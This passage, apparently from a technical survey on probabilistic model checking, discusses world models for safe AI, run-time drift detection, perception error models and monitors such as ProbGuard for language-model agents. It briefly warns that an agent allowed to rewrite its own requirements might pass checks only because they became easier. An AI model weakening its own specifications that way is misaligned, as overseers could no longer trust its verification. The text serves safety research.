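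That result shows that the model was good enough for choosing better actions, but not that its probabilities were right, because a model can rank two actions correctly with the wrong probabilities for both. The model's states may also leave out history that affects what happens next. The simulator draws water currents at random, and the model treats each leg of the route as independent of the last, but a real current that pushes the vehicle off course on one leg will probably still be there on the next.

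Biologists have compared predictions with outcomes more directly. They often do not know the mechanism they are studying, so they treat the model as a hypothesis. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a probabilistic model of a cell signalling pathway whose predictions researchers later validated in laboratory experiments.

In recent work on software agents that also checks predictions against events, Wang and Wei report that their learned Markov chain warned of violations in driving scenarios up to 15.84 seconds ahead, at a threshold that raised no false alarms. This is useful evidence for a monitor, but a monitor only has to score dangerous situations as worse than safe ones, which it can do even if its probabilities are too high or too low. To test the probabilities, an engineer would have to collect all the situations in which the model predicted, for example, a 10% risk, and check whether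 about 10% of them ended in a violation.

### The dispute over open environments

All these tests require an engineer to list the relevant states and observe enough runs. Researchers disagree about whether anything similar is possible for AI systems that act in the world at large. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification. These correspond to the model, the property and the model checker in probabilistic model checking.

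Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that such a proof holds only relative to the world model. They favour proof partly because tests cover only some of the situations that a capable system might meet. Any claim that a system is safe also depends on assumptions about the world, and a written model at least lets other people examine those assumptions and try to refute them. The model can leave many things open, as an interval MDP does, provided that the possibilities it allows include what really happens. For example, a proof that a robot arm cannot reach beyond a fence does not need a model of the people on the other side.

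Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that mathematical proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. He thinks the most serious threats involve systems, such as the human body and human societies, that nobody can model in enough detail. He adds that nobody could collect the data about present conditions that a prediction would require. In 2018, Dennis and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about robots and chose to verify only the robot's decisions.

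Optimisation strengthens the critics' case, because a program that searches many policies for the best predicted result tends to pick one whose predicted result is too high. Suilen, Parker and colleagues saw this on a small scale when policies computed from point estimates performed worse than predicted. A very capable AI system would search far more widely, and might find a plan that is safe in the model only because the model omits the harm the plan would do.

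Neither side believes that a complete model of the world is possible, but they disagree about whether an incomplete one can be cautious enough to be safe and still precise enough to be useful. For the fruit-picking robot, the range of 0.609 to 0.896 is correct but too wide to help the grower decide what to do. In an open environment, a correct range might run from almost 0 to almost 1. An incomplete model is more likely to be both safe and useful for a closed system with well-understood physics, where engineers can restrict what the machine can affect.

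The practical work that followed has leaned towards such systems. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme launched under Dalrymple's direction, with electricity networks among its intended applications. Formally verified model checkers and certificates have made errors in the calculation less likely, but they cannot reveal a missing state. Methods for finding faults in the model itself are less mature. For example, Mysore's score pointed in the wrong direction in half of its settings.

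## Keeping the model accurate while the system changes

A model that fits a fruit-picking robot in June may no longer fit it in September. Leaves may have grown over the fruit, the gripper's blades may have gone blunt, or the robot may have learned to try fruit it used to skip. Such changes in the environment, the hardware or the robot's policy can cause drift, which means that the model's probabilities no longer match the system's.

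### Why a new policy is the hardest change

The robot's ordinary work produces data about wear and about its surroundings. Blunt blades cause more failures in the picks the robot makes every day, and these failures appear in the log. The environment can change suddenly or vary with the time of day, but the robot usually meets the new conditions in states it visits often.

A new policy can take the robot to states it has rarely visited, where the model is based on little data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse delivery agent. After training in the main corridor, the agent identifies a rarely visited shortcut as a better route. Its learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the agent has never encountered the forklifts that drive there.

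Suppose the agent has made 2,000 trips through the corridor and five through the shortcut, all without a collision. The observed collision rate is zero on both routes, so a planner that uses point estimates will treat them as equally safe and choose the shorter one. The 95% upper bound on the risk per trip is 0.15% for the corridor but 45% for the shortcut, so robust verification would reject the shortcut. For an action the system has never taken, Schnitzer and colleagues use the full range from 0 to 1.

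Delgrange describes an existing safeguard called safe policy improvement. It considers every model consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it improves on the current one in all of them. After five trips through the shortcut, collisions are still frequent in some of these models, so the agent would stay in the corridor. The standard methods need a lot of data and do not scale to large state spaces.

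### The run-time loop

To keep a model up to date, a program repeats four steps while the system works:

1. Monitor: record each transition, such as a failed pick, with its time and the policy in use.
2. Update: revise the estimate or range for each uncertain probability.
3. Re-verify: compute the required properties again with the new values.
4. Adapt: if a requirement no longer holds, switch to a configuration that meets it, or stop and call for help.

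For example, if the fruit-picking robot's pick failure rate rises from 0.30 to 0.35, its probability of success falls from 0.861 to 0.841, below the required 0.85. Raising the retry probability from 0.80 to 0.90 then increases the probability of success to 0.881.

*Model Evolution by Run-Time Parameter Adaptation* (Epifani, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2009) introduced the KAMI framework, an early version of this loop. KAMI uses Bayesian updating in the second step and can trigger automatic reconfiguration in the fourth. Epifani and colleagues tested it in numerical simulations of a service built from several web services. More recently, AgentGuard has applied a similar loop to language-model agents.

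In the version Zhao and colleagues built for an underwater vehicle, engineers design the model's structure once, before the mission. The loop updates only the rates, so it cannot add a missing state. Zhao and colleagues also want the verification to run independently of the robot's planner, so that a fault in the planner does not also disable the check.

Fang, Calinescu and colleagues (2022) point out that such systems often respond only after a violation. Their paper, *PRESTO*, uses parametric model checking to predict violations. If the pick failure rate rises steadily from 0.30 by 0.1 per 1,000 picks, it will reach the robot's limit of 0.329 after about 290 picks, which may leave time to order new blades.

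### How much of the past to use

Suppose the robot has made 1,000 picks at a failure rate of 0.3 when the rate jumps to 0.5. This lowers the robot's true probability of success to 0.766. After 100 more picks, the log contains about 350 failures in 1,100 picks, so the cumulative estimate is only 0.318. With that estimate, the model gives a success probability of 0.854, so the robot still appears to meet its requirement.

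Using only the most recent picks makes the estimate respond faster, but also makes it less precise:

| Picks used | Average estimate 100 picks after the jump | 95% margin of error | Picks after the jump until the average estimate passes 0.329 | Chance of exceeding 0.329 if the rate stays at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.318 | 0.03 | 170 | 2% |
| Last 500 | 0.340 | 0.04 | 73 | 8% |
| Last 100 | 0.500 | 0.10 | 15 | 29% |

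With a window of 100 picks, the estimate is above the limit more than a quarter of the time even if nothing has changed. The cumulative estimate reacts too slowly to a change, and it gets slower as picks accumulate. If the change came after 10,000 good picks instead of 1,000, the estimate would take about 1,700 more picks to exceed the limit.

If the failure rate p changes gradually, an engineer can calculate the best window size. Suppose the rate changes by v per pick and the window contains W picks. The picks in the window are on average W/2 picks old, so the estimate lags by about vW/2. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/W). With v = 0.0001 and p near 0.3, the combined error is smallest at about 350 picks, where it is typically 0.03. If the drift is ten times slower, the best window grows to about 1,600 picks, but the error only falls to 0.014.

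### Forgetting gradually

Exponential forgetting reduces the weight of each observation as it gets older, instead of dropping it suddenly at the end of a window. If λ is a number slightly below 1, an observation that is i picks old has weight λ^i. The estimate is the weighted fraction of failures:

p = Σ λ^i yᵢ / Σ λ^i

Here yᵢ is 1 if that pick failed and 0 if it succeeded. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted observations that would give the same precision. It equals (Σ λ^i)² / Σ λ^(2i), which approaches (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) as the record grows. With λ = 0.98 it is 99, so the estimate is about as precise as one from a window of 100 picks. A hundred picks after the failure probability jumps from 0.3 to 0.5, the estimate averages 0.473.

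The program needs to store only the two sums. After each pick it multiplies both by λ, adds the new outcome to the upper sum and adds 1 to the lower one.

In *Using Observation Ageing to Improve Markovian Model Learning in QoS Engineering* (2011), Calinescu, Johnson and Rafiq added this kind of forgetting to the Bayesian updating of Markov chains, weighting each observation by how long ago it was made. They simulated a bioinformatics workflow that calls 18 web services and must succeed with probability at least 0.95, which requires one of those services to succeed with probability at least 0.991. When that service's success probability briefly fell to 0.990, the method with forgetting detected the violation and plain Bayesian updating missed it. If old observations lose weight too quickly, the estimate oscillates.

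The published curves are averages over 100 simulations, which hides most of the noise. With about one call per second and weights that fall by 0.1% per second, the effective sample size is about 2,000. The estimate for a single system therefore has a standard error of about 0.002, which is at least as large as the drop it is supposed to detect, so an operator watching one workflow would often get the wrong answer.

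Adaptive filters have nearly the same effect. After each observation, they change the estimate p to p + ε(y − p), where ε is a small constant step size. *Evolving Markov Chains* (2024) uses such a rule for data streams that switch between regimes, such as day and night traffic, and represents each regime by its own chain. It proves that the expected value of the estimates converges to the true probabilities while a regime lasts. The estimates keep fluctuating because each new observation changes them. With ε = 0.02, they fluctuate about as much as an estimate from a window of 100.

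### Detecting a sudden change

A program can also keep its whole record until it detects a change, and then start again. *Interval Change-Point Detection for Runtime Probabilistic Model Checking* (Zhao, Calinescu and colleagues, 2020) presents such a method for interval Markov chains. It uses the IPSP estimator, whose range normally narrows with each observation but widens again if the observed frequency leaves the range the experts gave. Checking for this takes almost no time.

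When the range widens, a slower analysis estimates when the change happened. It computes how likely the data would be for each possible time of change, samples times according to those likelihoods, and derives a new range from the observations made after the sampled times. It then corrects the estimates made between the change and its detection, so that the operator can work out how much harm the change has already done.

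In the tests, the experts' range was 0.2 to 0.4, and the true probability began at 0.3:

| Change after observation 500 | Detected at | Estimated time of change |
|---|---|---|
| Jump to 0.7 | 690 | 504 |
| Jump to 0.5 | 976 | 492 |
| Jump to 0.4 | never | – |
| Jump to 0.7, back to 0.3 after 100 observations | never | – |
| Gradual rise to 0.7 over 400 observations | 1,003 | 651 |

The delays occur because the cumulative frequency has to pass 0.4 to trigger detection, which takes about 500 further observations at a rate of 0.5 and may never happen at a rate of 0.4. A window of 500 observations let the method detect the jump to 0.4, at observation 924. A narrower initial range let it detect the brief jump to 0.7, but it then missed the return to 0.3. Together, the two adjustments produced four false alarms on data with no change. Each analysis took less than a second.

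The program does not have to choose between keeping all its data and discarding everything. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) describes a method that weighs the two possibilities after each new measurement. If κ is the assumed probability of a change at each step, the weight on keeping the old data is

(1 − κ) × L_keep / ((1 − κ) × L_keep + κ × L_reset),

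where L_keep is the probability of the new measurement according to the old data, and L_reset is its probability after a fresh start. Suppose the robot evaluates picks in batches of 20, κ is 0.01, the old data give a failure rate of 0.3, and a fresh start treats all rates as equally likely. Ten failures in a batch leave a weight of 98% on the old data, but 14 failures leave only 31%.

Suilen, Parker and colleagues adapted their anytime learning method to sudden changes by limiting how many observations the old range can count for. Without a limit, this number grows with every batch, so new data have less and less influence. They tested the limit on a chain of 30 states in which one action usually moves the system forward, another usually sends it back to the start, and a third does either with equal probability. After 100 to 100,000 runs, they swapped the transition probabilities, making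 the best action the worst. Of the methods they compared, only the one with linearly updating intervals found optimal policies both before and after the swap, and it adapted faster with a lower limit.

Even with a limit, the ranges shrink too fast. With a limit of 100 observations and batches of 100 picks, each batch halves the width of the range as long as the data agree with it. After five such batches, the width has fallen from 0.2 to about 0.006, but the estimate depends mainly on the last few hundred picks and could easily be wrong by 0.05.

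### Guarantees that survive drift

Most guarantees for learned models assume that the true probabilities stay fixed. Schnitzer and colleagues, for example, assume independent samples from a system with one unknown but constant set of parameters. Suilen, Parker and colleagues left PAC intervals out of their experiment with changing environments because, they write, PAC guarantees "lose all meaning" when the distribution changes.

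One part of the guarantee does survive. The Okamoto bound also holds for independent trials with different probabilities, but the interval then covers their average over the record rather than the current value. If the probability can move by at most v per pick, that average is within vW/2 of the current value for a window of W picks. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total error is therefore at most

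√(ln(2/δ) / 2W) + vW/2.

With v = 0.0001 and 95% confidence, the best window has about 570 picks and gives a margin of 0.085. This method cannot narrow the margin further, however long the robot works, because old picks go out of date as fast as new ones arrive. The engineer must also justify v with evidence from outside the log, such as bench tests of blade wear, because slow changes in the past do not show that the next one will be slow.

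Sudden jumps require an assumption about how often they happen. *Adaptive Filtering Algorithms for Set-Valued Observations* (2022) analyses an adaptive filter whose target jumps between a finite number of values, and gives a mean squared error proportional to the step size ε. It states that this holds even if the target changes as fast as the filter adapts. That cannot be true for jumps of a fixed size, because the filter would spend much of its time catching up, however small ε is. For the fruit-picking robot with ε = 0.02, jumps between 0.3 and 0.5 that happen more often than about once in 400 picks add more error than ordinary noise does.

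If jumps are at least 10,000 picks apart, a window of the last 500 picks is free of them at least 95% of the time. The guarantee can still fail in the remaining time, at most 5%, which comes just after a jump, when the robot may be in danger.

If the engineer can justify limits on the probabilities, robust verification doesn't need a limit on how fast they change. In an interval model, a probability can take a different value within its range at every visit to a state, so the result covers any drift within the ranges. Suppose the robot's pick failure rate stays between 0.2 and 0.5 all season, positioning succeeds with probability 0.95, and the retry probability is 0.80. The probability of success then stays between 0.766 and 0.896, however the failure rate changes within its range. The lower bound is below the required 0.85, so the grower would still need to track the failure rate.

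### The cost of verifying again

A model checker that takes ten minutes is no use to a robot that has to choose its next move in seconds. In *Run-Time Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking*, Filieri, Ghezzi and Tamburrelli (2011) argue that traditional tools may not be suitable for run-time use as they are.

One solution is parametric model checking, where the slow symbolic analysis can run before the system starts, as Gerasimou and Zhao point out. The fruit-picking robot then only has to evaluate its formula with the new values, but adding a state such as "fruit dropped" means deriving a new formula.

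If the model is too complex for a formula, the program can reuse earlier results after a small change to the system. *Incremental Runtime Verification of Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2012) introduces techniques for doing this with MDPs, implemented in an extension of PRISM.

Certificates can also avoid repeating the whole computation. The values x0 = 0.85, x1 = 0.895 and x2 = 0.68 prove that the fruit-picking robot succeeds with probability at least 0.85, and they remain valid for any pick failure rate up to 0.328. As long as the upper end of the estimated range stays below 0.328, the robot only needs to check three inequalities, and it has to solve the model again only if one of them fails.

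These savings apply to a single configuration, so the underwater vehicle would still have twice as many plans to check for each additional chain.

### How adaptation changes the data

Each verification result affects what the system does next, and therefore what it can learn. Suppose eight of the robot's first ten retries fail through bad luck, and the controller turns retries off. The robot then collects no more data about retries, so its estimate of their success rate stays too low, even though half would succeed. If the first retries had gone unusually well, the robot would have kept retrying and corrected the estimate. Mistakes that make an action look too bad can therefore last much longer than mistakes that make it look too good.

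In the experiment with the 30-state chain, the program learns before the swap that one action moves forward with probability 0.95, another with 0.05 and the third with 0.5. After the swap, it soon learns that the action it had rated best now nearly always fails. Its estimates still include the old data, which make the third action look better than the one that has become best, so it may settle on the third and never try the best one again. Suilen, Parker and colleagues found that the program needed some random exploration. In the main experiment, it followed its planned action with probability 0.8 and otherwise picked one of the others.

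When a system operates near people, scheduled, supervised trials of actions it has stopped using are safer than random exploration. Between trials, the estimated range for each action's failure rate should be widened. If the rate can change by at most 0.1 a month, a three-month-old range should extend 0.3 further in each direction.

A change of policy can also look like a change in the environment. If the robot starts trying to pick fruit behind leaves, its failure rate will rise even though the blades and the orchard have not changed. A change detector would then discard the old data, which are still correct for fruit in plain view. The engineer can avoid this by recording which policy was in use and how visible each fruit was, and comparing only picks made under similar conditions.

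### Delgrange's agenda for models that recalibrate themselves

Delgrange (2026) proposes agents that learn a model of their environment, verify it and measure its reliability in one continuous process. If a requirement holds by too small a margin, the verifier could reject a policy update, request more data or direct exploration towards the critical states. The verifier would mark the warehouse shortcut as uncertified until the agent had enough data about it.

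The plan depends on a measure of how wrong the learned model's predictions may be in each region. This measure would limit how far ahead the agent plans. If the model's one-step predictions are wrong by at most 0.001 for any event, its predictions over 50 steps are wrong by at most 0.05. An agent that can tolerate an error of 0.05 could therefore plan 50 steps ahead in a well-explored corridor, but hardly at all in the shortcut.

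The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments of its own. Other work has demonstrated some of the parts:

| Part of the proposal | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards derived from formal requirements | Translations from temporal logic, including some logics with PAC guarantees | Wider use of the learnable logics |
| Verification during learning | Methods that block unsafe actions or learn a safety proof with the policy | Methods that scale without an accurate model of the dangers or known dynamics |
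| Safe policy updates for large problems | Theorems for deep reinforcement learning, published in 2026 | A practical algorithm that uses the learned model to choose actions |
| Measured error of the learned model | Bounds demonstrated in 2022 and 2023 | Bounds that stay valid as the policy changes |
| New models written during operation | Separate tools for generating and checking them | A demonstration of the whole loop |

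The missing bounds matter most when the system drifts. Delgrange writes that current estimates of a model's error are conservative and often assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored state space. A new policy violates the first assumption, and the shortcut violates the second. Updating the bounds during operation would help in places the agent visits. Elsewhere, they could at most show that the agent has too little information.

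In the last part of the proposal, a language model writes a new model when the agent encounters something unfamiliar, and a model checker tests it. Delgrange acknowledges that the generated programs may be inconsistent, that repeated verification may be too slow, and that errors may grow as the abstraction or the specification drifts. In the proposal's example, a corridor is blocked and the language model revises both the model and the specification. Changing the route is reasonable, but the requirement to avoid collisions should not change. If the agent can rewrite its own requirements, it may pass the next check only because they have become easier to meet.

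## Neural-network components and language-model agents

Many autonomous systems contain neural networks, which nobody can translate state by state into a Markov chain. A vision network accepts far more images than a Markov chain could list, and a language model can answer the same prompt in countless ways. Modellers therefore describe only how such a component behaves in situations relevant to the requirement, and estimate how often each behaviour occurs.

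### From a classifier's errors to transition probabilities

Suppose the fruit-picking robot photographs the space in front of its arm before each pick, and a network labels the image "clear" or "blocked". An engineer tests the network on 1,000 images for which the right answer is known. The counts form a confusion matrix:

| True situation | Labelled "clear" | Labelled "blocked" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
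| Clear | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Blocked | 8 | 92 | 100 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the transition probabilities. The network labels a blocked space "clear" with probability 0.08 and a clear space "blocked" with probability 0.05. The model's states have to record both the true situation and the label, because the robot acts on the label but the result depends on the true situation. If the robot picks whenever the label is "clear", and the space is blocked for one fruit in ten, the arm hits something on 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.8% of fruits. The robot also needlessly skips 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5% of them.

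The network's overall accuracy of 94.7% would be the wrong figure to use, because it implies an error rate of 5.3% in both situations, which is too low for blocked spaces. Dividing by the column totals is also a mistake, because the result depends on how many blocked spaces the test set contains. Only 8 of the 863 images the network labelled "clear" show a blocked space, or 0.9%. In an overgrown orchard where 40% of spaces are blocked, that share would be 5.3% for the same network.

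The engineer should also account for the size of the test. With 8 errors in 100 images, the 95% interval for the probability of missing a blocked space is 0.035 to 0.152, so the collision rate could be between 0.35% and 1.5% of fruits. An interval model can include this whole range in the verification. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) is about building cautious models of this kind.

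### Vision-guided aircraft, cars and robots

Research on controllers with neural perception usually divides the system into a sensor, a perception network, a controller and the physical dynamics. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) groups the controller with the dynamics, because established model-checking techniques can handle both, and separates them from the sensor and the network. An engineer can then ask what the network would have to guarantee for the rest of the system to be safe. If the fruit-picking robot's controller waits for two "clear" labels before it picks, one sufficient assumption is that the network never labels a blocked space "clear" twice in a row. The engineer still has to find out how often the network breaks that assumption.

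Confusion matrices provide a way to answer this with probabilities. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) reviews earlier work that used them to model a vision network that guides a taxiing aircraft. That work combined the matrices with run-time guards, which check individual inputs or outputs of the network. Suppose a guard flags 15 of the 100 blocked images as doubtful, including 6 of the 8 errors. If the robot never picks on a flagged image, only 2 errors in 100 remain, and the collision rate falls from 0.8% to 0.2%. However, the robot is delayed further whenever the guard flags an image of a clear space.

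DeepDECS, a framework published by Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues in 2024, produces controllers that can allow for a neural network's mistakes instead of assuming that every label is right. It combines verification of the network and measurements of its uncertainty with a Markov model of the whole system, then synthesises a controller for that model. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report its use in controllers for mobile robots and in a system that manages drivers' attentiveness in cars that share control with them.

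The classification probabilities estimated for a perception network apply only if the test images resemble those the system will meet. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) takes them from a confusion matrix measured on a "representative dataset", which may be simulated or real. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) adapts the DeepDECS approach to conditions that change after training. Its method monitors the network over a window of recent inputs and uses redundant networks, so that the robot can keep working with one while another is repaired.

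*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* criticises earlier methods for lacking guarantees that hold for a finite sample. Conformal prediction addresses this by returning a set of possible answers instead of one. It uses a separate collection of labelled images to decide how large these sets must be to contain the true answer with, for example, 95% probability. A safety shield can then block any action that would be dangerous under at least one answer in the set. The 95% is an average over images like those in the labelled collection, so the errors could be concentrated in one condition, such as fog.

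### When successive errors have a common cause

A model that draws a new label from the confusion matrix for every image treats the errors as independent, which is often false for camera images. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) points out that a network's output depends on lighting, texture and pavement moisture. These conditions hardly change from one image to the next, so an image that follows an error is more likely than average to produce another.

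Suppose the grower allows at most one collision per 1,000 fruits. The engineer makes the robot take two photographs and pick only if the network labels both "clear". If the errors were independent, the network would miss a blocked space twice with probability 0.08² = 0.0064, and the collision rate would be 0.64 per 1,000 fruits, which is within the limit.

Now suppose the errors come mainly from low sun, which affects one fruit in ten. The network misses a blocked space with probability 0.53 in low sun and 0.03 otherwise, so the average is still 0.08. The probability of missing it twice is 0.1 × 0.53² + 0.9 × 0.03² = 0.029, so the true collision rate is 2.9 per 1,000 fruits, nearly three times the limit. A third photograph would help much less than the model predicts, because the true probability of three misses is 0.015 rather than the model's 0.0005.

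Assuming independent errors can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. If the robot keeps photographing a blocked space until one photograph is labelled "clear", the model with independent errors gives it a 57% chance of picking within ten photographs. The true figure is 34%, because in good light most blocked spaces keep their correct label.

The confusion matrix cannot show whether errors on successive images are correlated, since shuffling the images would leave it unchanged. The engineer has to test the network on image sequences in the order the robot took them. In the example, the network misses a blocked space with probability 0.08 overall, but 0.36 if it missed the same space in the previous image. A few hundred pairs of successive images of blocked spaces would show the difference clearly.

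One remedy is to include the light condition in the state and use a separate confusion matrix for each condition. But only about ten of the 100 blocked images were taken in low sun. With five errors in those ten, the 95% interval for the error probability is 0.19 to 0.81. A simpler remedy is to keep one matrix and let the error probability vary between 0.03 and 0.53 for each photograph. The bound is valid, but the worst case for two photographs is 28 collisions per 1,000 fruits, ten times the true rate.

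### Checking a language model's choices in a known MDP

Verifying language models involves two tasks that need different evidence. In the first, engineers already have an MDP of the environment and want to know how well a language model chooses actions in it. In the second, they have only records of an agent's behavior and must learn the probabilistic model from them.

The first task needs no estimation if the language model always gives the same reply to the same prompt. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) describes a tool that works through the MDP from its initial state. The tool turns the current state into a prompt, sends it to the language model, and extracts an action from the reply. It then adds only the states that this action can lead to, and repeats the process for each of them. When there are no new states,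 every choice is fixed and the result is an ordinary Markov chain, which Storm can check. The tool extends COOL-MC, an earlier program that does the same for reinforcement-learning policies.

Gross and colleagues tested five small open models on three simple tasks. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a slippery grid of 16 squares to reach a goal without falling into a hole. A move goes in the chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. These are the results for falling into the water:

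| Policy | Probability of falling in | States reached | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0.98 | 17 | 15,276 s |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 17 | 13 s |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.96 | 17 | 3 s |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.96 | 17 | 14 s |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 4 | 0.5 s |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.18 | 14 | under 1 s |

Mistral satisfies the requirement "never fall in", but its chain has only four states, too few to contain any route to the goal, so a second query for the probability of reaching the goal would return 0. A policy that always chooses "up" would produce exactly this result, because it would keep the player sliding back and forth forever in the top row, where there are no holes.

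In a taxi task, three of the five models were certain to run out of fuel. In a simplified stock market, Llama went bankrupt with probability 0.15, while the DeepSeek model exceeded the five-hour limit. These models are far weaker than current frontier systems, so the figures are weak evidence of what language models can do today. The experiments do show that the method gives exact answers and can compare models on the same task.

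Almost all the running time was spent waiting for language-model replies. The DeepSeek model, which writes out its reasoning before answering, took about 15 minutes per state on Frozen Lake. At five seconds per reply, querying a model once for each state of an MDP with a million reachable states would take 58 days. Storm can solve MDPs of that size in seconds or minutes.

The result covers the combination of language model, prompt and action parser, so rewording the prompt creates a new policy to verify. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seed to make the replies repeatable. A deployed model that samples its replies may select a different action each time. Building the chain would then require the probability of each action in each state, which their software did not provide. Engineers could estimate these probabilities by repeating each prompt, but that would bring back statistical error.

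The more serious restriction is that the policy must be memoryless, meaning that it chooses actions based only on the current state. Most agents include earlier steps in the prompt, so their next action depends on the whole conversation. Treating each conversation as a separate state would satisfy this restriction, but the number of states would grow exponentially with the length of the task.

The same difficulty appears when researchers model the text itself. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) treat each string that a language model might write as a state, and the probability of each next token (a word or part of a word) as a transition probability. They keep only the most likely tokens at each step, for example the three that cover about 90% of the probability for Gemma, and represent all other continuations by a final state.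 Storm can then compute, for instance, how likely the text is to become biased.

A model that keeps three tokens per step has 59,049 possible ten-token continuations. If those three tokens cover exactly 90% of the probability at each step, only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% remains in the model after ten tokens. If the computed probability of biased text is then 5%, the true probability is between 5% and 70%.

### ProbGuard: a Markov chain learned from an agent's runs

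When no MDP of the agent's environment is available, engineers can record what the agent does and learn a Markov chain from the records. ProbGuard, by Wang, Wei and two co-authors, uses such a chain to warn of unsafe behaviour before it happens. It needs only the sequence of situations the agent passes through, so it can monitor language-model agents as well as other software.

An expert first defines what counts as unsafe and chooses predicates, which are statements that are true or false in any given situation. A state is one combination of their truth values. In Wang and Wei's example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The predicates are "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the agent has been away for at least the time limit". Three predicates give at most eight states, and each additional predicate can double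 that number.

ProbGuard then counts transitions in recorded runs. In the example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, so that transition has probability 0.168. ProbGuard also smooths the counts. While the agent works, the model checker PRISM computes the probability of never reaching an unsafe state from the current state, written P=? [G ¬unsafe]. If this probability is below a threshold θ, ProbGuard intervenes. It can halt the agent or add a warning to its prompt that names the rule at risk, the current state and the transition of concern. For example, with θ = 0.9, a predicted probability of 0.86 triggers a warning.

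The stove example also shows that predicates can easily omit relevant history. An agent that has been away for one minute is in the same state as one that has been away for nine, so the chain gives both the same probability of exceeding the limit. Wang and Wei avoid this problem for traffic laws with deadlines. One law requires a car to move within ten seconds of a green light if nothing is in the way. They combine the learned chain with a counter that starts at 100 when the obligation arises and goes down by one every tenth of a second. The combined state records how much time is left, but this requires up to 103 copies of each original state.

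ProbGuard is fast enough with small models. A PRISM query took 430 milliseconds on average in the household tasks. Because the chain does not change during operation, ProbGuard can instead compute the answer for every state in advance, and looking one up took less than 50 milliseconds for a chain with 32 states.

### Warnings on the road

Wang and Wei tested ProbGuard on seven simulated driving scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law. The driving software, Apollo, uses neural networks and hand-written rules but no language model. They learned each chain from 30 recorded runs of the scenario. A higher threshold makes the monitor stricter:

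| Threshold θ | Shortest warning | Median warning | Longest warning | False alarms on safe drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 6.22 s | 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 9.33 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 s | 15.84 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor raised an alarm before every violation and on none of the safe drives, which is impressive for so little data. But three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. The shortest warning was 0.01 seconds, while the monitor needs about 0.1 seconds for its own computation. Wang and Wei recommend this threshold based on the same safe drives they used to measure the 0% false-alarm rate, so the rate on new drives may be higher.

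The longer warnings at 0.7 have little value because the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive. Wang and Wei compare ProbGuard's warning times with those of an earlier system, REDriver, which gave no warning in three scenarios at its loosest setting. They report false alarms for ProbGuard but not for REDriver, so the comparison does not show which system better separates dangerous drives from safe ones.

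### Halting and re-prompting a household agent

The second test used simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, again with 30 recorded runs for each chain. Without a monitor, every run either completed its task or became unsafe. The last column gives the remainder after these two outcomes, which consists of runs that achieved nothing but did no harm:

| Intervention | Unsafe | Completed | Neither |
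|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% | 0% |
| Halt below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 22% |
| Halt below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 38% |
| Halt below 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 74% |
| Halt below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 87% |
| Re-prompt below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 38% |

ProbGuard's strictest setting reduced unsafe runs by 94%, but much of this reduction came from halting 87% of all runs. Halting the same share at random would have left 5.3% of all runs unsafe and 7.7% completed. ProbGuard left fewer unsafe and more completed, so its predictions contain information, but it improved on random halting by much less than 94%.

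Re-prompting makes better use of the predictions. It cut unsafe runs by about two thirds and preserved four fifths of the completed runs, but the agent did not complete more tasks with a monitor than without one at any setting. The interventions mostly turned unsafe runs into unfinished ones, which is worthwhile to prevent a kitchen fire but not to prevent a broken plate.

### Useful warnings without certified probabilities

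Thirty runs are too few for the guarantees Wang and Wei analyse. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, their PAC analysis requires 185 to 1,016 runs for the one property that the monitor checks. The uniform guarantee would take about 530 to 100,000 runs in the household tasks. In driving, conditioning numbers of 10 million to 100 million rule out the uniform guarantee. These numbers are so high because a car stays in the same abstract state for more than 99.9% of steps.

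Wang and Wei say they wanted to test whether the monitor is useful with realistic amounts of data, not to certify it. The limited data still affects how an operator should read the output. If 15 of 30 runs end in a violation, the 95% interval for the probability of staying safe is 0.31 to 0.69, which covers nearly the whole range between the loosest and strictest thresholds in the driving tests. With 30 runs, the Okamoto bound guarantees an error of at most 0.25 at 95% confidence.

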